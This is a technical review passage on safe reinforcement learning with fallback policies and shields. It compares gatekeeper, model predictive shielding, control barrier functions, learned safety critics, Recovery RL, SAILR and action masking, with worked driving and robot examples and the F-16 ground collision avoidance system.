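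Gatekeeper also depends more on its forecast than model predictive shielding does. If a cyclist the sensors had missed rides onto the crossing half a second into the drive, the car can no longer stop in time, whereas under model predictive shielding it would already be braking. A designer who doesn't trust the 3-second prediction should shorten it, but if it falls below 2 seconds, the car can't clear the crossing within the prediction at its present speed, so gatekeeper brakes too.

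Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much a plan can lose compared with the best possible one. Let $L$ be a running cost that is zero while the agent does exactly what the task policy wants and positive otherwise. For a plan made at time $t_k$ with search horizon $T_H$ and switch at $t_s$, the loss is at most

$$\bar{B} = \int_{t_s}^{t_k+T_H} L \, dt$$

Before the switch, the plan copies the task policy and incurs no loss. No plan can have a loss below zero, so this plan's loss exceeds the best plan's by at most the loss it incurs after the switch. For example, suppose $L$ is 1 whenever the agent deviates from the task policy, the horizon is 3 seconds, and a wall forces the car to switch after 2 seconds. Then no other plan could follow the task policy for more than one extra second. The agent can compute this bound while it runs, and a large value is a sign that the fallback is poor.

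Searching over a single number takes little computation. In a simulated formation flight in which several aircraft had to avoid obstacles and weapon zones, Agrawal and Panagou report finding nearly optimal plans in 1% of the time a general-purpose trajectory optimiser took.

### Backup control barrier functions

A switch between two policies can be abrupt. The car in the earlier example holds its speed at one moment and brakes with full force the next. A backup control barrier function instead adjusts the task policy's command gradually, and uses the fallback only to compute the limits on that command.

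A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state, positive where there is room to spare and zero at the limit. For the car approaching an obstacle, with gap $g$, speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, it is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The controller doesn't forbid $h$ from shrinking, since the car has to be able to approach things. It limits how fast $h$ may shrink, to a rate proportional to what is left:

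$$\dot{h} + \kappa h \ge 0$$

The constant $\kappa$ is a design choice (the general theory allows other increasing functions of $h$). Under this condition $h$ can decay towards zero but never passes it. If the car's acceleration is $a$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$, and solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

For a car at 20 m/s with $b = 5$ m/s² and $\kappa = 1$ per second, a gap of 80 m gives $h = 40$ m, and the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². At 60 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. At each moment the controller solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the task policy's command.

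Most systems have no formula for the room left after a recovery. Chen and colleagues compute it by simulating the fallback from the current state and taking the smallest of the safety margins along the path and the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal safe set. Alongside the simulation, the controller solves a second set of equations to find how a small change in the present command would shift each later point on the path. Each point gives one constraint on the command. In practice the controller checks a finite number of points, and Chen and colleagues describe how to bound the resulting error.

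An ordinary control barrier function can leave the controller with no permitted command, for instance when a designer forbids the car from touching the obstacle but ignores its momentum. The backup version always permits at least the fallback's own action. If the agent takes that action, the fallback's predicted path does not change, so no margin along it shrinks and every constraint on those margins holds. The terminal safe set guarantees the same near the end of the path. For the car, the acceleration limit never falls below $-b$ while $h \ge 0$, so full braking is always allowed.

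The resulting safe region depends on the fallback. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with methods that compute the largest possible safe region directly, and found that a good fallback gave a region nearly as large in many practical problems.

At the crossing, though, this controller does no better than model predictive shielding. An emergency stop would leave the car 2 m short of the crossing. With $\kappa = 1$ the formula requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and the car slows to a stop before the crossing. To get across, it would have to pass through states from which braking would leave it stopped on the crossing, and the constraint rules out all such states.

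### Why these methods are too cautious

In their review, Kim and colleagues attribute this caution to what they call "safety evaluation on backup". The methods check whether the agent could safely run the fallback now or very soon, not whether it could safely carry on with the task. The car at the crossing had a safe path ahead, but the layer overruled the task policy because the fallback path, which the car didn't need to take, was briefly unsafe.

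To compare the methods, the review looks at the states in which each one leaves the task policy's command unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions. Let $\text{Valid}(s, T_S)$ mean that the plan "task policy for $T_S$, then fallback" is safe from state $s$ and reaches the terminal safe set. If $\Delta t$ is the control interval, model predictive shielding accepts $s$ when

$$\text{Valid}(s, \Delta t)$$

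and gatekeeper accepts it when

$$\text{Valid}(s, T_S) \quad \text{for some } T_S \text{ with } 0 < T_S \le T_H$$

If the search horizon $T_H$ is at least $\Delta t$, then $\Delta t$ is one of the switching times gatekeeper tries, so gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. Model predictive shielding is the special case in which $\Delta t$ is the only candidate. In the crossing example, gatekeeper also accepts a state that model predictive shielding rejects.

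The relation to backup control barrier functions is almost as simple. Suppose the barrier controller leaves the task policy unchanged in a state and in all nearby states of the recoverable set. Then the task policy can run for at least a short time without leaving that set, and the fallback works from whatever state it reaches. This is a valid plan, so gatekeeper accepts the original state too. The argument can fail at the edge of the region where the barrier controller is inactive, because the task policy might need correcting immediately afterwards.

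Kim and colleagues then ran the methods in simulation with the same fallback. In one scenario, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to reach the end of a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s. The fallback was to drive to a pocket in the side wall, the only shelter, and wait. In the other, a car drove in a clear lane of a five-lane highway. Its fallback was to change to an empty lane farther over, crossing a lane where another vehicle was driving.

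| Method | Steps under task policy, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Steps under task policy, highway | Mean computing time, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.33 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.31 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.86 ms |

In the hallway, the two methods that failed sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper sent it there once, then let it leave as soon as a later switch to the fallback was valid, and the robot reached the goal. On the highway, gatekeeper kept the car going straight, while the other two methods made it change lanes unnecessarily. All three cars finished the road. Testing the candidate plans in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.30 ms without changing its behaviour.

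These figures average only five runs per scenario, and Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, is also a co-author of the review. Both scenarios suit a search over switching times because the fallback is awkward for a while and then becomes easy again. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the scenarios, although the theorem doesn't. The review also lists other limits. With a search horizon under 1 second, gatekeeper would brake at the crossing too, and a coarse grid of switching times can miss a valid one. A weak fallback makes all three methods cautious.

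### Planning a better recovery

Another way to reduce caution is to improve what the agent does after the safety layer intervenes. A fallback such as "brake to a halt" does not depend on the task. If the agent's planned path runs into an obstacle, stopping is safe, but going around it would be just as safe and would get the agent closer to its goal.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the check from model predictive shielding and replace the recovery action. When the check fails, a planner looks for the sequence of $n$ further steps that solves

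$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n} \; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n) \quad \text{subject to every } s_i \text{ being recoverable}$$

Here $Q$ is the task policy's learned estimate of future reward, so the planner accounts for reward beyond its horizon. "Recoverable" means recoverable by the original fallback. The agent takes the first action of the plan and then checks the task policy again. If the planner finds no suitable plan, the agent uses the original fallback, so the safety guarantee still holds.

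The planner also provides training data for the task policy. The algorithm records each rejected action with a large penalty, and the planner's replacement with the reward it earned. The task policy thus learns how to get around the obstacle. With ordinary shielding, it would learn only that approaching the obstacle leads to a halt.

Banerjee and colleagues measure the value lost to recovery as the gap between the best achievable value and the value of taking the recovery action and then acting optimally, averaged over the states where the layer intervenes. They prove that, with unlimited planning effort, this gap is at most proportional to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of planning steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, seven more planning steps roughly halve the bound.

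The tests covered 13 simulated tasks with a five-step horizon. In the eight with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, against 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. (I averaged these from the paper's table. Its text gives 24.7 and 124.1, but the 76% reduction it claims matches the table.) In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through gaps in two thick rotating walls. One version of that agent earned 13.0 points with planning and −0.9 with the plain shield, which kept pushing it back out of the first gap. Planning helped much less for a wheeled robot facing moving obstacles, with 105 interventions against 145 and a return of 7.4 against 6.3. Three algorithms that discourage violations during training but have no shield earned negative returns on all eight tasks. They had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

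The method needs an exact, deterministic model of the world. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised Python, which would use up most of the car's half-second interval, although Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to cut this a lot. The method also remains conservative in one way, because every state in the plan has to be recoverable by the original fallback. The planner can choose better among these states but can't add to them.

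### When safe switching earns nothing

That restriction can eliminate all of the agent's reward. Miller and colleagues give an example with a start state, a middle state and an unsafe state. In the start state, the fallback stays put and the task policy moves to the middle. In the middle, the fallback leads to the unsafe state and the task policy moves back to the start. The agent earns 1 point for each step under the task policy.

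Only the start state is recoverable, so a layer that keeps the agent in the recoverable set blocks the task policy at every step, and the agent earns 0 forever. But the task policy is safe, since it moves back and forth between two safe states. Always following it would earn $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 points with $\gamma = 0.9$. Dynamic shielding also keeps the agent at the start, because any plan that moves has to pass through the middle. Gatekeeper lets the agent move if it plans two steps ahead, because following the task policy for two steps and then the fallback returns the agent to the start and keeps it there.

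Miller and colleagues take a different route. They treat the switching rule itself as a policy to optimise, with "task policy" and "fallback" as its two actions, and they replace the reward in unsafe states with a penalty of

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and $n$ is the number of states. In the example this is about −13.7. The most that a run can earn in total is 10. A fixed rule that is ever going to reach the unsafe state does so within $n - 1$ steps, here two, and by then discounting has reduced the penalty only to −11.1. So an unsafe run always ends up below zero, while a safe one never does. If the best achievable total is at least zero, the best policy is therefore safe, and it also earns the most reward of any safe policy. A version of the theorem covers random transitions, with a larger penalty.

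An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the rule without a model of the dynamics. The learned rule was compared with a conventional one, which computes the states the system could reach, in 100 randomised simulations per scenario. In a cruise-control task, the learned rule kept the experimental controller in charge 65% of the time, against 20% for the conventional rule. For an aircraft following another among obstacles, it did so 89% of the time, against 48%. The conventional rule kept the experimental controller in charge more of the time in two other scenarios, by 78% to 53% for a single vehicle with an obstacle and by 54% to 47% for a group of four aircraft.

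Neither rule broke the safety constraint in these runs, but the learned one has not been proven safe, because the theorem applies to the optimal policy and nobody knows whether a trained neural network has found it. Miller and colleagues picked their networks from those that had been safe in testing, which is good evidence that they will be safe in similar situations and weaker evidence for others.

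### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn or lost their sense of which way is up. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to prevent these crashes, and the air force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014. The pilot acts as the task policy, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up at about 5 g.

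The trigger closely resembles the check in model predictive shielding. The flight computer repeatedly simulates the recovery from the aircraft's current state and compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map. The computer takes over when that path comes too close to the ground and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that kept pulling them up would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would soon switch it off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the mission second, and avoiding collisions third. The fallback is quick and strong, so the recoverable set reaches almost down to the terrain and the system can wait until the last moment to intervene.

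In May 2016 a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dropped into a steep dive, the system rolled it level and pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. The US Air Force released the cockpit video that September. By the early 2020s, the operator and the manufacturer had officially credited the system with saving about ten F-16s. Each save they counted rests on a judgement that the pilot wouldn't have recovered in time, which is harder to make when the pilot was disoriented than when he was unconscious.

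The system has no true terminal safe set. A jet can't stop in mid-air, and a wings-level climb is safe only until the fuel runs out or the ground rises. The manoeuvre gives the pilot time to wake up, and if he doesn't, the system may have to step in again.

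## Learning the fallback and learning when to call it

The F-16 system works because engineers know that a hard pull-up saves the aircraft and can simulate one accurately. A robot arm learning to pull one block out of a pile has no proven manoeuvre for when a block starts to topple, and no exact equations for how it will fall. The agent has to learn whatever is missing, which may be the fallback's behaviour, the rule for calling it, or the dynamics of the world. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers trained neural networks for the fallback and the rule, and gave up most of the guarantees. A method from February 2026 learns the dynamics and keeps a conditional guarantee.

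### Learning to undo the task

A robot practising a task needs someone to put everything back after each attempt, and if it knocks an object out of reach, practice stops until a person arrives. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by training a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy acts as the fallback and is rewarded for returning to the kind of state in which the attempt began. The method treats an action as safe if the agent can undo it.

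Let $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ be the discounted reset reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then runs the reset policy. The task policy's action goes ahead only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is, apart from discounting, the probability that the reset will succeed.

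During training, the task policy runs until the rule stops it or it reaches its time limit. The reset policy then runs for a fixed number of steps, and both policies learn from the experience. If none of the last $N$ resets has ended close enough to a starting state, a person has to step in, which the paper calls a hard reset. As the reset policy improves, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ rises in states farther from the start, and the rule lets the task policy go farther. So the agent learns both the fallback's behaviour and its initiation set, which grows outwards from the starting states.

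This order lets the fallback practise close to home before it has to work from far away. In one simulated test, the task policy had to remove a peg from a hole and the reset policy had to put it back, earning reward only when the peg was fully in. The rule kept the peg near the hole at first and gradually let it move farther away, and the reset policy learned the insertion. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned it.

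A neural network's estimates can be badly wrong in states it has never seen, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 of them from different random starting points and stopped the task policy if any one gave a value below $Q_{\min}$. With a single network, the agent failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many hard resets. But in a small grid world, the version that used the lowest of the networks' estimates couldn't solve the task at high thresholds because it was so cautious that it hardly explored.

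In the puck task, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. For a simulated running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and reached a higher reward, since the ordinary agent wasted much of its practice at the bottom. These figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, which in most experiments was all five.

The method has no guarantee, and according to the paper, an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. An action that can be undone also isn't necessarily safe. The running robot earned its reset reward for standing up near its starting point, so a robot trained this way could knock someone over on the way back and still earn the full reward. The method also can't handle harmless tasks such as gluing two parts together, because no policy can return from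 the finished state.

### Estimating the risk of an action

A more direct approach is to learn how likely an action is to end in failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a network they call a safety critic. With $c(s) = 1$ in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the critic learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

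where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, this is the probability that the agent ever fails. The designer chooses a threshold $\varepsilon$, and the agent samples only from actions with $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon$. There is no separate fallback, so if every action in a state is over the threshold, the rule has nothing to offer.

The critic learns from failures, so training begins where they do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow robot with a person nearby. There, the agent learns an easier task with an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, and fails often. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on separate runs in which the agent already obeys the threshold, because if reckless actions usually follow a careful one in the data, the critic will rate the careful action as dangerous too. The agent then moves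 to the real task, where it keeps the filter and also receives an adjustable penalty for risky actions.

They tested the method on a navigation task, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, and report substantially fewer falls and drops than earlier methods, along with faster learning. The approach assumes that the dangers are similar in both settings, so a critic trained on dry floors would underestimate the risk of walking on wet ones.

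Discounting by $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ can also give an unavoidable collision a low risk estimate. The car from the earlier examples needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and chooses an action every half-second. At a gap of 49 m, holding its speed for one more step leaves 39 m, which makes a collision unavoidable. If the car then brakes fully, it collides eight steps after the decision. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, a perfectly accurate critic therefore gives holding speed a risk of $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. If the threshold is 0.3, the car holds its speed and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

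With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, the risk would be 0.43 and the critic would block the action. But a higher discount isn't always better. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of critic in *Recovery RL* and found that if $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is too high, the estimated risk spreads over so many states that the critic barely distinguishes safe ones from unsafe ones.

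### A separate policy for recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues add the fallback that the safety critic lacked. The agent has a task policy that cares only about reward and a recovery policy that tries to make $Q_{\text{risk}}$ as small as possible:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

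The agent applies this rule at every step, so a recovery lasts until the task policy proposes an acceptable action, which may be one step later. The recovery policy only has to bring the estimated risk below the threshold, since there is no terminal safe set to reach.

Before training, the engineer collects failures on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a simple program steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from various places. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, the program guided the gripper to the block and added random jolts once the gripper was close. The critic and the recovery policy learn from this data first, and then all three networks keep learning while the agent practises.

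*Recovery RL* ran its experiments on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and measured successes divided by violations. Its method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best. The competitors included the method of Srinivasan and colleagues and four others that train one policy for both reward and safety. Every method that used a critic pre-trained it on the same failures. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the score was 3 times higher than the better of two competitors, over three runs. The ratio is the same for 100 successes and 10 violations as for 10 successes and one violation, but the separate counts show that the success rate was mostly similar and there were fewer violations.

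The paper leaves formal guarantees to future work. If the critic is accurate and the recovery policy lowers the risk, the agent will mostly avoid failures, but neither condition is easy to check.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since an agent that can predict a failure could call a person instead. But it also means the critic had detected the danger and the fallback couldn't escape it, either because the warning came too late or because the recovery policy was poor. A learned fallback is likely to be weakest close to failure, because the agent gets less new experience there as the critic gets better at avoiding danger, and each violation ends the run.

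Other results in the paper fit this explanation. In the block task, performance fell sharply without the deliberately collected failures, but much less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after the initial training. They therefore learned about failure mostly from the engineer's data. The standard set had 20,000 steps, but the agent performed well with 1,000, though not with fewer. A recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics also did much better in the block tasks than one that picked the action with the lowest estimated risk. The paper suggests that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

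### Comparing the task policy with the fallback

An absolute risk threshold can trigger a fallback that is riskier than the action it replaces. Suppose a car is on ice, where braking leads to a crash with probability 0.6 and steering gently with probability 0.3. A rule that brakes whenever the crash probability exceeds 0.2 would replace gentle steering with braking and double the risk.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the two instead. Their method, SAILR, uses an estimate $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ of the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the fallback $\mu$. The fallback takes over only if

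$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of using the fallback straight away and $\eta$ is a small tolerance. On the ice, the difference for steering is $-0.3$, so the car steers.

The risk of a whole run under the rule equals the risk of using the fallback from the start, plus the discounted differences from this comparison at each step. With accurate estimates and $\eta = 0$, no step adds to the risk, so the agent is at least as safe as one that runs the fallback throughout. For this guarantee, the fallback only has to be safe from the initial state, not from every state.

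With imperfect estimates, the bound on the probability of failure (itself slightly discounted) becomes

$$\bar{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates fall short of what they should be, given the estimates for the next state. If $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1 - \gamma$ multiplies $\sigma$ by 100. A critic that starts from sound estimates and is off by at most one percentage point in each state can have a $\sigma$ of almost 0.02, which puts the bound above 1 and makes it useless. For the error term to add no more than five percentage points, the critic would have to be accurate to within about 0.025 percentage points in every state. The theorem is a good explanation of why the rule makes sense, but it can't be used to certify a typical neural network.

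Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in simulation on two tasks. In one, a small robot earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay in a region narrower than the circle, and its fallback was to brake. In the other, a running robot had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On both tasks SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than three methods based on cost budgets, and on the running task it caused orders of magnitude fewer. The researchers made the trigger more cautious than the theory requires by giving states a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to danger. Engineers supplied the fallbacks, so the tests show that learned or approximate triggers can work with a sensible fallback, but they don't show that the agent can learn both.

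### Learning the dynamics

The remaining possibility is to keep a trusted fallback and learn how the world responds to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction with a margin of error that widens where data is scarce. From the current state, the model forecasts the effect of the task policy's next action and up to $N$ steps of the fallback. Each forecast is a region $E_t$ that should contain the true state with very high probability. The task policy may act if

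$$E_0,\dots,E_N \subseteq S_{\text{safe}} \quad\text{and}\quad E_N \subseteq S_{\text{term}}$$

This is the test from model predictive shielding with a widening tube in place of a single path. The tube comes from formulas rather than repeated simulation, which would need many runs to rule out rare failures. Certifying with 99% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 safe simulated runs for every decision.

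The bound on total risk is the sum of the risks allowed at each step. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the limit was $10^{-4}$ per step over 1,000 steps, so the guarantee is that at least 90% of runs are safe. It requires that the agent starts in the terminal safe set, the models are well calibrated, and the true distribution of future states is close to Gaussian. The paper tested the last condition, and in the tasks with obstacles the forecasts failed the symmetry test at nearly every step in the second half of a 20-step horizon. The condition therefore didn't hold exactly, but a test with 5,000 samples can detect harmless deviations, so the tube wasn't necessarily unsafe.

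The method also requires some knowledge of the "unknown dynamics", because an engineer needs some model to compute the linear fallback and terminal safe set in advance. For the hopping robot, the fallback came from the simulator's equations.

The shielded agent acts in the real environment, and the Gaussian processes learn a model from the recorded data. The task policy then practises inside this model without a shield, since violations there do no harm. The table gives the average return over five runs at the end of training and the share of runs that stayed safe. Dynamic shielding had the exact equations and faced no random disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are standard methods that limit expected cost and have no fallback.

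| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Reach a target past an awkward obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

By the end of training, the shield kept every run safe in all ten tasks, but violations occurred early on because the models, like learned critics, need data to become accurate. The hopping result is less impressive than its 1,000 points suggest. The shield overrode the task policy at every step, so the robot stood still and earned only the bonus for staying upright. The paper attributes this to the small region in which its linear fallback provably works, a limitation that hand-built fallbacks also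 have when the model is known.

The comparison doesn't include learned critics or recovery policies, so it can't show whether a learned model with a fixed fallback does better than *Recovery RL* or SAILR on the same task.

### What the task policy learns from being overruled

When a fallback replaces an action, the way the training data records the replacement affects what the task policy learns. Suppose the delivery robot from the corridor example is next to the open stairwell, its dock is through the next doorway, and every move succeeds. Each step has a reward of −1, the dock is worth 20, a fall is worth −100, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving forward is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 17 = 14.3$, because the robot can then turn right into the dock. Turning right now is worth −91. The task policy proposes to turn right, and the fallback moves the robot forward instead.

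| What the learner records | Value it learns for turning right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback's action and its outcome | none | nothing discourages the proposal |
| The proposed action and the fallback's outcome | 14.3 | turning right looks as good as moving forward |
| The proposed action, a penalty of −1 and the end of the run | −1 | the policy learns to move forward |

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried the first two. When the task policy learned from the fallback's actions, it kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely completed the task. They therefore attach the outcome to the action the task policy proposed. The task policy then learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment, and it performs much better. But this training does not teach a robot to stop turning towards the stairs, so it will fall as soon as someone removes the recovery policy.

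SAILR penalises interventions to learn a policy that is safe without the shield. In the training data, a run ends with a reward of −1 when the shield intervenes, although the fallback actually goes on to bring the agent to safety. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this data. Dynamic shielding also penalises rejected actions.

How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards. In a long version of the corridor, reaching the dock in $k$ steps is worth $-10 + 30 \times 0.9^k$, which is less than −1 if $k$ is 12 or more. A robot that far away would do better to trigger an intervention, which ends the run with a penalty of −1, than to walk to the dock. SAILR rules this out by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always has a permitted action can then collect at least 0 by continuing, so the best policy never triggers the fallback.

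For this to work, every state must have at least one permitted action. Comparing actions with the fallback ensures this, because the least risky action in a state can't be riskier than the fallback, but other triggers may not. In the running task, Wagener and colleagues tried a simple rule that intervened when the predicted height came close to the limit. There were no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the shield. They think this was probably because the rule rejected every action in some states. A learner can then earn plenty of reward on the way to such a state and accept the −1 at the end. A trigger that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the shield.

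The theorem for the unshielded policy adds $\varepsilon/|R|$ to the earlier bound, where $R$ is the penalty and $\varepsilon$ here is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can be as high as 100. If the penalty is −1, the policy's return must be within 0.01 of the best possible to add at most one percentage point of risk. A penalty of −100 allows a gap of 1 but roughly doubles the bound on how much reward the agent may lose by avoiding interventions.

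In the Gaussian-process method, a simulated run that becomes unsafe ends without a penalty, so the learner loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards. That loss may be smaller than what it gains by taking the risk. At the end of training, the learned policies were still unsafe without the shield.

Frequent interventions are a problem even if the designer never intends to remove the shield, because each one is a chance for the fallback to fail, and learned fallbacks do fail. If every recovery is equally likely to fail, a task policy that needs one on every trip has about fifty times as many accidents as one that has learned to need one only every fiftieth trip.

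## Checking a whole option before it is chosen

Most of the safety layers described so far check only the next action and rely on a fallback to take over if needed. Some manoeuvres, however, can't be safely interrupted partway through. If a car brakes halfway across a junction, it stops in the path of traffic. The safety layer therefore has to check the whole manoeuvre before the car sets off.

### Masking, replacement and projection

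Such a layer needs a verdict on each option and a rule for acting on it. Let $\varphi(s,o)$ be 1 if the layer has verified that option $o$ is safe to start in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues, in their survey of provably safe reinforcement learning, describe three rules. They define them for single actions, but the rules work the same way for options:

- Replacement lets the policy choose first. If the layer hasn't verified the choice, it substitutes a verified one, which may be a random pick or a fixed fallback.
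- Projection also lets the policy choose first, but substitutes the verified choice closest to the original.
- Masking removes the unverified options before the policy chooses.

With masking, the policy over options $\Pi$ becomes

$$\Pi_m(o \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} \varphi(s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

Suppose a car at a junction has a 50% chance of pulling out hard, a 30% chance of pulling out gently and a 20% chance of waiting. The layer has verified only pulling out gently and waiting.

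| Rule | Pull out hard | Pull out gently | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Replacement by waiting | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement by a random verified option | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Projection | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Model predictive shielding is a form of replacement, and control barrier functions are a form of projection. Projection needs a distance between choices, which is easy to define for two accelerations but not for "turn left" and "wait". Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the permitted options, here three to two, but the layer has to check every option at every decision. This takes little computation for an agent with four manoeuvres but a lot for one with thousands of steering commands. The mask must also leave the agent enough choices to learn from.

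The survey compared the three rules on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs each. All three kept the quadrotor safe, and replacement earned the most reward on average. These results are weak evidence about manoeuvres, because the quadrotor's actions were mostly continuous. The survey's mask for continuous actions keeps only a box around the middle of the range, which can exclude many safe actions. A mask over a short list of manoeuvres doesn't have this problem.

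### Masks over driving manoeuvres

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) studied a car waiting to turn at a junction without traffic lights. Its four options are to wait or to accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

Options make the check computationally feasible. A car that chooses among four actions every 0.2 seconds has $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible courses through a five-second crossing. If it instead chooses one of four options for the whole crossing, it has four courses, each with 25 positions to check. To get this reduction, Isele and colleagues have to assume that every vehicle picks one manoeuvre and sticks to it until the crossing is over, apart from small corrections.

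The layer predicts that each traffic car will keep its speed. It surrounds the predicted position with a region of uncertainty that starts at 2 m and grows over time, to allow for some braking and accelerating. It also predicts the controlled car's path under each option. If the regions overlap at any moment before the controlled car finishes crossing, the layer masks that option. If it masks all three options for crossing, the car waits, which is possible because it starts from a standstill outside the junction.

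The guarantee is probabilistic. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a vehicle strays more than $k$ standard deviations from its predicted path in the dangerous direction is at most $1/(2k^2)$, provided that errors in both directions are equally likely. The margin in the experiments was meant to cover six standard deviations, which gives a bound of 1.4% per vehicle and 7% for five vehicles. The true risk is probably much lower, because the inequality holds for almost any distribution, but this isn't proven. Isele and colleagues improve the bound by assuming that drivers try to avoid a crash. In their example, accounting for the other driver steering away increases the margin from three standard deviations to 7.6, which lowers the bound from 5.6% to 0.9%. Neither bound covers a driver who is trying to cause a collision.

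One network was trained to keep as far as possible from other cars and another to minimize how much they had to brake. The first had no recorded collisions in 20,000 simulated crossings. Training still helped with the mask in place, and after about 7,000 crossings the network rarely came within 10 m of another car. It did better than a fixed rule with a larger safety margin, but it ran out of time more often. The simulated drivers follow a standard model and react to the car in front of them, which also helped prevent collisions.

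A mask that relies on a likely prediction can fail when someone does something unlikely. Suppose a car is about to move into the next lane, where another car is 5 m behind it and driving at the same speed. The lane change takes 2 seconds. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) uses a rule that assumes the other cars keep their speed and lane, and cancels the change if the predicted gap falls below a threshold. The predicted gap here stays at 5 m, so a threshold of 4 m allows the change. But if the driver behind accelerates at 3 m/s², their car gains 6 m in those 2 seconds and the cars collide.

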